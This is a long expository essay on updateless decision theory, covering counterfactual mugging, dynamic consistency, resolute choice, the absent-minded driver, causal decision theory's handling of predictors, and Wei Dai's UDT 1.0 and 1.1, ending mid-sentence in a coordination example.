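# Updateless decision theory: whether agents that stop learning can be coherent and reach equilibrium

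## What it means to be updateless and to stop learning

Under updateless decision theory, a rational agent should follow the overall plan of behaviour that looked best before it had seen anything. It should do what that plan prescribes for the situation it is in, even if another action would now lead to a better result. Under standard theories, the agent should instead take whatever action looks best given everything it has seen so far. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and many of the people who have worked on it since want to know how very capable artificial agents would reason about themselves and each other.

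An agent that has permanently fixed its plan has, in some sense, stopped learning. Could such an agent be coherent, and could several of them be in equilibrium, each with no reason to change its plan given the others' plans? Some writers expect very advanced agents to end up this way, with nothing left to learn and all their commitments made. That expectation is hard to judge without first defining "stop learning" and "coherent", because people in this debate use these terms for several different things.

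### Counterfactual mugging

Discussions of updatelessness usually begin with a thought experiment from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) retells with smaller sums. Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what the agent would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

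The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigned before the observations in question, here one half to each side of the coin. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write it as a function π from observations to actions, and they count the agent's memory as part of what it observes. To judge a policy *ex ante* is to judge it by the prior, from before the observations. Only two policies matter here:

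| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $450 is ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000.

Suppose the agent *updates*, meaning it revises its probabilities based on what it has seen. When it sees heads, its probability of heads rises from one half to 1 and the $1,000 no longer counts toward the expected value, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An updateful agent, which chooses each action by its revised probabilities, therefore keeps its money, even though it would gladly have bound itself to paying if offered the chance before the toss. The updateless agent also sees heads but pays, because paying is part of the policy that was best under the prior.

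In Nesov's version of the game, the prize is $10,000, which makes the policy of paying worth $4,950 ex ante. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed. With advance notice, it could sign a contract that costs it $1,000 if it refuses, and then even an updateful agent would pay. The agent also has no reputation with Omega to protect, because Omega will never come back. Nesov leaves open whether handing over the money is an example of winning.

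Most decisions contain no such conflict. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states the standard position for statistics, which is that a decision-maker who starts from a prior and updates it in the usual way is dynamically consistent, meaning that it later carries out the plan it made earlier. This is because the ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one term for every possible observation. Each term is the probability of that observation times the expected utility of the action the policy assigns to it, where utility is the value the agent puts on an outcome. If each term depends only on its own action, the agent can wait for an observation, pick the best action for it, and still do what the best policy prescribed. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on tails depends on the action on heads, so an agent can't maximise the terms one at a time.

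Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, whichever policy the agent has, then paying is worth $500*q* − $50 and refusing is worth $500(1 − *q*). Paying is better when *q* exceeds 55 percent, or 50.5 percent with Nesov's larger prize.

An updateless agent's best policy depends more on its prior than on the predictor. A reader commenting on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", a being who rewards exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and No-mega's reward is also $1,000. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if the probability of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. Other readers answered that an agent who has met Omega can all but ignore No-mega, which seems sensible but is itself updating. The advice to judge by the prior is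 therefore incomplete until someone specifies which prior to use and how far back it should come from.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes puzzles in which updateless reasoning benefits the agent doing it from puzzles like this one, where it benefits other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. Intuitions split over the second kind. One can refuse to pay on the grounds that the coin has landed, the tails world does not exist, and paying would only lose $100. The argument for paying is that an agent who wanted beforehand to be the kind that pays can only be that kind by paying when asked. Demski and colleagues compare the updateless agent to a utilitarian whose population is its own possible selves, because it gives up a little in one world so that another self gains more. The comparison explains the behaviour well enough, but it will not persuade anyone who denies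 that merely possible selves have a claim on them.

Omega is contrived, but deterrence has a similar structure. When retaliating would badly harm the agent itself, a threat to retaliate works only if the other side believes the agent would carry it out after the threat had failed, when retaliation no longer does any good. Demski and colleagues give mutually assured destruction as their example. An agent that chooses each action by what it expects that action to achieve from then on cannot credibly make such a threat.

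### Ways to stop learning

Taken literally, to stop learning is to take in no more information. This is nearly always a mistake, because the agent gives up evidence that could improve its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* cites I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way will always seek out free evidence that may bear on its decision.

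An updateless agent still makes observations, since it has to see how the coin landed to know whether to pay. But it stops revising the prior it uses to judge policies, which is then called a *frozen prior*. Its policy can still include much of what people ordinarily call learning. For example, a doctor's policy might be to try two drugs on fifty patients each and then prescribe whichever did better. She can choose that policy once, using her prior, and never reconsider it, and her prescriptions will still follow the evidence. Since no patient's outcome depends on what she would have done had the trial gone the other way, she will prescribe just as an updateful doctor with the same prior would.

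A frozen prior makes a difference when the branches depend on each other, as they do with Omega, and it may also do so when the prior left something out. Soto raises the case of an agent that comes upon a radically new idea after setting its prior. Its policy was the best available by the old probabilities, but those covered only what the agent could conceive of at the time. For example, the doctor's policy doesn't cover a third drug that nobody had thought of.

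An agent could also stop learning because it has nothing left to find out, but knowing everything doesn't determine how it chooses. Even if two agents both know every fact, including how Omega's coin fell, one that judges by its latest probabilities will refuse to pay, while one that judges by its prior from before the toss will pay. Soto doubts that any agent could know everything, since there is always an infinite amount left to learn, much of it mathematical.

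Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing on decision theory had prompted Dai's proposal, objected to how Soto's essay conflated these ideas. The essay had described the updateless agent as "scared" of learning more than its prior contained. Yudkowsky commented that he did not recognise the idea in this description. He argued that a rational agent should never have to stay ignorant unless another agent goes out of its way to punish it for knowing things. On his account, learning is reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that branch of events, and an agent that does this cannot be harmed by finding something out.

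The payoffs in the mugging support his claim. An updateful agent that settles its answer before the toss expects $450. If it sees the coin first, it refuses to pay on heads, so its expected payoff, judged from before the toss, is $0. The updateful agent should therefore be willing to pay any amount less than $450 to avoid seeing the coin before it settles its answer. The updateless agent expects $450 whether or not it looks.

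Soto conceded that "scared" had perhaps been an unfair caricature. He replied that the real issue is whether to let a later action *depend* on a piece of information. Dependence lets an agent respond well to the facts, but it can also let others steer the agent. Consider a buyer whose policy is to accept any final offer below what the goods are worth to him. A seller who knows this will make a very high final offer. A buyer who ignores final offers is safe from that seller, but he loses the deal with an honest seller who cannot go any lower. Which policy is better ex ante depends on how likely the buyer thought each kind of seller was. Soto claims that no rule settles such questions independently of the agent's beliefs. Agents with different priors will settle them differently, and their policies may clash when they meet.

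Yudkowsky is right that updatelessness does not require ignorance, and Soto agrees. But Soto's difficulty remains. An agent can read and remember everything and still act badly if it used a poor prior to choose how to respond to that information.

### What counts as coherent

In one sense, an agent is coherent if it keeps to its plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who always plans to save for her retirement but never does, because her preferences reverse as each chance to save comes near and she chooses one more small indulgence. The updateful agent facing Omega ends up in a similar position because its probabilities change, while its tastes stay the same.

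An updateful agent that foresees its own refusal can avoid breaking a plan by never planning to pay, in which case it expects $0. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* uses a stricter test: a plan should be rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out. "Rational to choose" means, roughly, that the agent could rationally settle on the plan if it were sure of following it. The agent that foresees its refusal fails this test, because it would settle on paying if it were sure of following through, but it would not carry out that plan. The updateless agent passes both tests trivially, because acting on its earlier plan is what makes it updateless.

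Economists more often mean that an agent's preferences fit expected utility: one can assign utilities and probabilities such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. This requires transitivity, among other things. An agent who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* must also prefer *x* to *z*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex violates transitivity by preferring computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He will pay a dollar each time to trade his computer for one he prefers. If he starts with C and $100, after three trades he has C again and $97.

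Paying Omega does not show a flaw of this kind. Paying ranks above refusing under the prior and below it under the updated probabilities, but each ranking on its own is consistent with expected utility. Nor does giving weight to what *would have* happened necessarily break an axiom. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that utilities that include counterfactual outcomes can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the classic conditions for expected utility, provided that those outcomes belong to the space over which the agent has preferences. This result gives only limited support to the updateless agent, which need not care about counterfactual outcomes for their own sake. It gives weight to the tails world because its prior did, and these axioms do not address whether it should keep using that prior.

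Demski and colleagues use another standard of coherence, which they call *tiling*. An agent meets it if, when offered the chance to modify itself, it would not change its way of deciding. They write that a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is "in some sense inconsistent". They consider tiling a rather strict condition, and causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about, fails it in well-known puzzles about predictors. The updateful agent fails it here because, before the toss, it would choose to modify itself into an agent that pays.

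An agent can meet some of these standards and fail others. The far-sighted refuser is coherent in two common senses, because it never abandons a plan it has made and its preferences fit expected utility at every moment, but it would still rather be a different agent.

### Equilibrium

Coherence concerns a single agent. For several agents, the standard notion is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. For example, two drivers, A and B, are heading toward each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight, and neither sees the other's choice before choosing. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

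| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could get 3 instead of 2 by going straight. Both going straight is not an equilibrium either, because either driver could get 1 instead of 0 by swerving. The other two cells are equilibria. The driver who swerves gets only 1, but would get 0 by going straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability one half and has an expected payoff of 1.5.

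Suppose both drivers are updateless, and each has a prior that gives the other an 80 percent chance of swerving. Going straight then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and swerving has 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Both go straight, and both get 0. Each followed the best policy by its own prior, and the preferences of both can be coherent. But they are not in equilibrium, because each responded to its prior about the other driver rather than to the other's actual policy. If they meet repeatedly, a policy can tell a driver to start swerving after enough collisions. But a driver will have such a policy only if its prior, before the first collision, gave stubborn opponents enough probability to make the policy worthwhile.

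## From keeping to a plan to updateless decision theory, 1955–2010

Economists first studied abandoned plans in cases where the agent's tastes change while its information stays the same. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Robert Strotz considered a person who plans her spending over time and may reconsider the plan at any later date. If she discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each further week of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same percentage, she will still like her plan when she returns to it. With other patterns of discounting, she will generally want to change it even though she has learned nothing new. For example, she may keep planning to save for retirement and never do it.

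### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose a saver values any sum at its amount divided by one plus the number of weeks she must wait for it. Today she must choose between two accounts. The open account lets her withdraw $120 after two weeks or $200 after three. The locked account pays $180 after three weeks and allows no early withdrawal, so the lock in effect costs her $20.

Today she values $200 in three weeks at 200/4 = 50, the locked $180 at 45, and $120 in two weeks at 40, so she would most like to choose the open account and wait for the $200. But in two weeks the $120 will be available immediately and worth 120 to her, while the $200 will still be a week away and worth only 100. She might deal with this in three ways.

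| Chooser | What she does | What she gets | Value judged from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Opens the open account, means to wait, withdraws early | $120 after two weeks | 40 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the early withdrawal and takes the locked account | $180 after three weeks | 45 |
| Resolute | Opens the open account and waits as planned | $200 after three weeks | 50 |

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that now looks best without asking whether she will carry it out. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best of the plans she will follow, paying for a lock if one is available. Strotz described both. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended the *resolute* chooser, who adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it was her plan. His case was largely practical, because the sophisticated saver pays $20 for a lock that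 the resolute saver doesn't need.

The obvious objection is that after two weeks the resolute saver turns down something she values at 120 for something she values at 100. If rationality means acting on one's current preferences, she is acting irrationally, however well off she ends up. Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that standard theories do require agents to privilege the moment of decision. McClennen's argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts that requirement. It is also unclear why the saver's earlier self should have the final say, since the two selves want different things.

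### When the plan has to work on other people

That last difficulty disappears when the agent wants the same thing throughout. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), described a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It announces that it will never pay for dams there, but once houses are standing, its best choice is to build the dams. People can work this out, so they build. The government's goals never change and nothing surprises it, yet choosing the best action at each moment gives it a result it likes less than the one a binding rule would give. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should often bind themselves to rules.

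Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) reduces the problem to one person. A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you qualify, the money will be in your account by morning, hours before you would drink, and you don't have to drink to keep it. Kavka ruled out side bets and other ways of binding yourself. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and in both cases drinking will only make you ill. If you know this at midnight, Kavka thought, you cannot intend to drink.

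A sophisticated chooser therefore stays healthy and gets nothing. A resolute chooser drinks, is ill for a day, and gets a million dollars. A naive chooser might do best, because she might intend to drink before she has thought about the afternoon, and then change her mind. But that works only because the billionaire pays for intentions. If he paid only for a correct prediction that she would drink, as Omega does for its own question, she would also get nothing.

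David Gauthier defended drinking the toxin, but his reasons don't extend to paying Omega. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held roughly that an agent should continue with a plan as long as it can expect to do better by carrying it out than if it had never adopted the plan. The toxin drinker passes this test in the afternoon, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. An agent whom Omega asks for $100 fails it, because the coin has landed heads and the agent would still have its money if it had never adopted the plan. The test also counts against carrying out a threat that has failed to deter, for the same reason. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, name Gauthier among the forerunners of updateless decision theory because he evaluated whole courses of action. The updateless agent goes further, since it keeps to the plan even in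 branches where the plan has left it worse off.

Game theorists have mostly sided with the sophisticated chooser. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Alice, who warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. In one Nash equilibrium, Alice would carry out the threat, so Bob doesn't steal. Game theorists usually rule this equilibrium out by requiring *subgame perfection*, meaning that every player's policy must also be the best one from each later point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. Alice's threat fails this requirement because revenge would only cost her more once Bob had stolen. An updateless Alice drops the requirement. Suppose a theft costs her $50 and revenge another $100, and Bob will certainly steal if she is known to be forgiving. A policy of revenge then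 lowers her expected loss if it brings the chance of theft below one in three, because she loses $150 if Bob steals anyway, compared with a certain $50 if she is forgiving.

### When planning and updating agree

The condition under which an agent can update freely and still do what the best plan prescribes takes only a few lines of algebra. Write *P(o)* for the prior probability of observation *o*, and *U(o, π)* for the expected utility, given *o*, of an agent with policy *π*. The ex ante value of the policy is

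V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · U(o, π).

Now make two assumptions: the agent's policy does not affect how likely each observation is, and what happens after *o* depends on the policy only through the action it assigns to *o*. Then *U(o, π)* can be written *U(o, π(o))*, each action appears in exactly one term, and the largest possible total is the sum of the largest possible terms:

max over π of V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ U(o, a).

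An updateful agent that has seen *o* picks the action with the highest *U(o, a)*. The best plan prescribes the same action, because multiplying every action's utility by the same positive number *P(o)* doesn't change their order. The two can differ only after observations with a prior probability of zero, where the choice of action doesn't affect the plan's expected utility.

Counterfactual mugging violates the second assumption. If *x* is 1 for a policy of paying on heads and 0 for refusing, the heads term is ½ × (−100*x*) and the tails term is ½ × 1,000*x*, so the same choice affects both terms.

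A policy can also violate the first assumption by changing what the agent is likely to observe. Soares and Fallenstein describe a rich artificial agent that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so an agent that picks the action with the best effects in its current situation will pay. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing never sees it. Kydland and Prescott's government is in much the same position, because its policy on dams affects whether it will ever find houses on the flood plain.

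A second case from Soares and Fallenstein shows that *evidential decision theory*, the main rival to causal decision theory, also has this trouble. It ranks actions by how good the news of taking each one would be. Here the trading agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. He then writes to the agent asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or there is one and he predicts that it won't. An evidential agent that receives the letter reasons that paying would mean there was no scandal, so it would lose only $100 million, while refusing would mean a loss of $150 million. It therefore pays. Ex ante, an agent that pays such demands expects to lose about $100.2 million, and one that refuses expects to lose $0.6 million. Neither agent's policy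 affects whether there is a scandal, only the circumstances in which the letter arrives.

Soares and Fallenstein give another argument for choosing whole policies. An agent that chooses policies can always pick the one that responds to each observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always act on the best policy. Judged by the prior, choosing policies can therefore never do worse than updating. The argument assumes that the prior is the right standard for judging the result.

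### A driver who cannot remember

Planning and updating can also seem to conflict when the agent learns nothing and only forgets. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), described a man who sits in a bar planning his drive home. The first motorway exit leads to a dangerous district (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he misses both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and he knows that when he comes to one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

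His policy can't tell the exits apart, so all he can choose is the probability *p* of continuing at any exit he meets. He leaves at the first with probability 1 − *p*, gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². The ex ante value is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. He would get 0 by always leaving and 1 by always continuing, so he does best by randomizing.

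Now he is on the road, with an exit in front of him. If he is following the plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. Over many such nights, three fifths of his arrivals at an exit are at the first one. Say he uses that figure as his probability of being there, and asks again what *p* should be from now on. If he treats the new *p* as governing this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

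3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon a plan that was the best available, without having learned anything he didn't foresee in the bar.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry offered one way out in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). They argued that the driver chooses only at the exit in front of him and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Each decision point then works like a separate player in a game with a shared payoff, and each player assumes that the other continues with probability *p* = 2/3. If the driver leaves now, he gets 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, an average of 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he reaches the second, where he leaves and gets 4 one time in three and otherwise drives on and gets 1, an average of 2. If he continues from the second, he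 gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

This is an equilibrium among the driver's own decision points, and the only one in this problem. At any other *p*, the advantage of continuing over leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which has the same sign as the slope of the ex ante curve. The driver at the exit therefore wants to continue if the plan has him continue too rarely, and to leave if it has him continue too often.

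The agreement depends on how he estimates where he is. He could split the 2/3 chance that tonight's drive includes both exits evenly between them, instead of counting arrivals. Adding the 1/3 chance that the drive includes only the first exit gives him a probability of 2/3 of being there. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would abandon the plan. Philosophers call counting arrivals *thirding* and splitting the chance evenly *halfing*, after the answers these rules give in a related puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing how often she has woken before.

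### What causal decision theory can recover

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the driver's case is typical. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate the result in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), if every decision point belongs to an exact copy of the agent, and the agent uses thirding, then causal decision theory permits every policy that is best ex ante. This means that an agent who expects to follow such a policy everywhere else expects no gain from departing from it now, much as in a Nash equilibrium. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer then try to extend the result to agents who face predictors and near-copies.

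They start from *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist normally takes both boxes, because her choice can't change what is inside. But suppose the predictor ran a simulation of her, and she gives a probability of one half to being that simulation. If she is, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it. By purely causal reasoning, taking one box is then worth on average ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

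The same reasoning applies to Omega's offer. Someone who sees heads might be the real agent after the coin lands heads, or part of the prediction Omega makes after tails. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real agent to end up with more money, paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, the same amount she would have calculated before the toss. So a causal decision theorist can pay without being updateless, if she accepts that she may be part of a prediction.

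Some predictors don't run simulations, so Cooper and colleagues let other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy through a mathematical function, and ask when she can treat that dependence as if it came from simulations of her. An exact simulation model exists when the function is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. If the function is merely continuous, simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has a definite slope everywhere, they can assign suitable beliefs without a simulation model. In the exact and differentiable cases, causal decision theory permits every ex ante best policy.

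Worse policies can pass the same test, which limits that guarantee. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora, who is drugged so that she forgets, faces the choice twice, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she testifies, 0 if only Theodora does, and 2 if both do. She believes that each of Theodora's choices depends on Dorothea's policy as if Theodora sampled three of Dorothea's choices and followed the majority five times in six. Causal decision theory with thirding then permits Dorothea to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, about 0.36, or 0. By their formulas, these policies are worth roughly 2.19, 1.68 and 2.08 to her. The first is the best of all possible policies, and the second is the worst. Someone who already knows the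 best policy can use the test to confirm that following it is causally rational, but she can't find that policy with the test alone.

Cooper and colleagues also show that the approach can fail when an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can make the predictor's response jump. In some of these problems, no reasonable rule for such beliefs makes causal decision theory always permit the best policy. Their main results concern an agent that does the same thing wherever it finds itself, like the driver, and they leave agents with several different observations to an extension. They also compute ex ante value by treating the policy as evidence about the predictor. This matters if, say, the predictor formed its opinion from the agent's DNA at birth, because a causal decision theorist looking ahead from any later moment would still plan to take both boxes.

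### Dai's proposal and its correction

Nesov posted counterfactual mugging on LessWrong in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice started. Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009 because Yudkowsky had been discussing an unpublished theory and Dai had tired of waiting for it. The post doesn't contain the name "updateless decision theory", which came later.

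Dai described the agent as a program, *S*, that receives an input *X* containing all its memories and sensory data and has to return an output *Y*. The world is a larger program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. The agent isn't sure which program the world is, so it considers several. For each possible *Y*, it works out how those programs would run if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, it maximises

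EU(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

Here *E* is a possible history of all the world-programs, *U(E)* is its utility, and *M(X, Y, E)* is the probability that this history occurs if the agent answers *X* with *Y*. Dai called *M* the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left open how it should work.

The agent never changes the probability of a world-program after seeing *X*. If a program never runs *S* on *X*, and nothing in it depends on what *S* would return for *X*, it contributes the same amount whichever *Y* the agent considers. The agent can then leave it out of the calculation, which has the same effect as ruling it out by updating. In counterfactual mugging, the tails program doesn't run *S* on "heads" either, but it does run Omega's prediction of what *S* would return, so the agent has to include it.

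If we leave out some of the detail about programs, the theories differ only in what they condition on. From here on, *E* stands for an expectation under the prior, *u* for utility, *a* for an action and *o* for the observation.

| Theory | Rule after observing *o* |
|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | Take the *a* with the highest E[u given a and o] |
| UDT 1.0 (Dai, 2009) | Take the *a* with the highest E[u given π(o) = a] |
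| UDT 1.1 (Dai, 2010) | Find the *π* with the highest E[u given π], then take π(o) |

UDT 1.0 differs from the evidential rule only in that it does not condition the expectation on the observation. The observation still determines which entry of the policy the agent is filling in. Causal decision theory keeps the observation and treats the action as an outside intervention, so whether an agent agrees to pay Omega depends on when she is asked. *Updateless Decision Theory* considers a version in which Omega makes its prediction from a scan of the agent. A causal decision theorist agrees to pay if she is asked to commit before the scan, but refuses if she is asked after the scan and before the coin is revealed, because her commitment can no longer affect the prediction.

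Besides choosing by policies, Soares and Fallenstein find a second idea in Dai's theory, that the agent chooses the output of its *algorithm* and so determines what every copy of that algorithm does. They illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner takes the other program's chance of cooperating, *q*, as fixed. It expects 2*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and both programs get 1. An updateless agent considers only the two outcomes in which the programs match, so it cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2014 that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of what "would" happen if a fixed algorithm returned a different output from the one it does return.

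In February 2010, Dai corrected a fault in UDT 1.0 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Demski and colleagues explain the fault with an example. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if the presses differ. It knows these rules throughout.

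The agent has two different observations, "first time" and "second time", and UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each separately. Let *r* be the probability it gives to the other press being red, and suppose it doesn't treat its current choice as evidence about the other one. Green is then worth 10(1 − *r*) and red is worth 5*r*, so red is worth more when *r* is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red both times and collect $5, and its expectation will prove correct. In terms of the driver's game, pressing red both times is an equilibrium among the agent's decision points, because changing either press alone would lower the payoff, but it is the worse of two equilibria.

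UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies as wholes, finds that green-green is worth $10, and presses green both times. If the agent were not told that it was the second time, UDT 1.0 would also press green both times, because both presses would respond to the same observation and a single choice would determine both.

In Dai's original example, Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each copy $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Two policies earn the money equally well, so the copies have to settle on the same one without talking. UDT 1.0 can still succeed if its mathematical intuition happens to be right about the other copy. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is sure that copy 1 will choose A, both get paid. But nothing guarantees that UDT 1.0 will have beliefs that lead the copies to different choices. UDT 1.1 doesn't need such beliefs,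 as long as both copies break the tie between policies in the same way.

The correction takes a lot of computation. An agent with two actions and ten possible observations has 1,024 policies to compare, and with a hundred observations it has about 10³⁰. But McAllister points out that the calculation doesn't depend on any input. The agent can do it once, remember the best policy, and then look up the action for each observation.

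### Acting as if it had learned

Like the doctor with her two drugs, an agent that looks up its answers can still respond to evidence. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone draws ten balls, one at a time, from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw the agent states a probability of red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the agent begins at 1/2, moves to 4/9 after a red ball and to 3/8 after another, and by the eighth draw is certain that every remaining ball is white. Updating would have produced the same probabilities, even though the agent judged its policy by the prior alone.

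The urn satisfies the condition for planning and updating to agree, since each prediction affects only its own score. The condition holds for some observations and fails for others in a variant of counterfactual mugging where the agent gets some evidence about the coin before Omega asks for money. Omega draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half have heads on both sides. It tosses the coin three times for practice while the agent watches, and then once more for the mugging. As before, it asks for $100 on heads and may pay $1,000 on tails.

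In version A, Omega pays on tails if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads *after the same practice tosses*. The agent's answer after one record of practice tosses then has no effect on its payoff after another, so the ex ante value is a sum with one term for each record. If *h* is the probability of heads given a record, paying after that record is worthwhile when 1,000(1 − *h*) is greater than 100*h*, or *h* is below 10/11.

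If any practice toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, so *h* is 1/2 and the agent should pay. After three heads, the probability that the coin has two heads is 8/9, so *h* is 17/18, which is above the threshold, and the agent should refuse. With only two practice tosses, both heads, *h* would have been 9/10 and the agent should still have paid. The best policy in version A is therefore to pay unless all three practice tosses were heads, and its expected value before any tosses is about $197. To an observer, the agent would appear to have learned about the coin from the practice tosses, although it doesn't treat the mugging toss in the same way.

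Version B changes only Omega's rule. On tails, Omega now pays only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads *whatever the practice tosses had shown*. An agent that refuses after three heads now forfeits the prize after every other record too. Paying every time is worth ¼ × $1,000 − ¾ × $100 = $175, refusing every time is worth nothing, and paying after only some records costs money and never wins the prize. So after three heads in a row, the updateless agent pays its $100 when the fourth toss comes up heads, even though it can work out that the coin probably has no tails side.

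How much the agent in version A responds to the practice tosses also depends on the bag. If its prior had put no probability on two-headed coins, *h* would be 1/2 after any record, and the agent would still pay after thirty practice heads in a row. An agent that started with the same prior and updated on the practice tosses would be just as sure that the coin was fair.

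## How players reach equilibrium by learning, and what a fixed prior changes

Priors about other people are harder to get right than priors about coins, because what people do may depend on what they expect others to do. Two people can therefore fail to reach equilibrium even if both reason correctly.

Ann and Ben want to have lunch together every day but can't agree on a place beforehand. If both go to the park, Ann gets 2 and Ben gets 1. If both go to the café, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 2. If they go to different places, they both get 0. Always meeting at the park is a Nash equilibrium, and so is always meeting at the café.

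Suppose Ann believes that Ben goes to the park each day with a fixed but unknown probability, independently of other days. If he went to the park on *k* of the first *n* days, she puts the chance of finding him there next time at (*k* + 1.5)/(*n* + 3), by ordinary updating from a prior that favours neither place. If that chance is *p*, the park is worth 2*p* to her and the café is worth 1 − *p*, so she goes to the park when *p* is above one third. Ben reasons the same way about her, with the places swapped.

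On the first day, each goes to their own favourite place and they miss each other. Ann's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.375, which is still above one third, so the same thing happens on the second day. Her estimate then falls to 0.3, and on the third day she goes to the café. But Ben's estimate has fallen by the same amount, so he goes to the park that day. Her estimate rises to about 0.42, and she goes back to the park while he goes back to the café. This three-day pattern repeats forever, and they never have lunch together.

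Ann and Ben both update correctly, and each follows the policy that is best by their own prior. An updateless Ann with the same prior would do exactly the same, because she too would think that nothing Ben does depends on her policy. In symbols, Ann's policy π_A maximises

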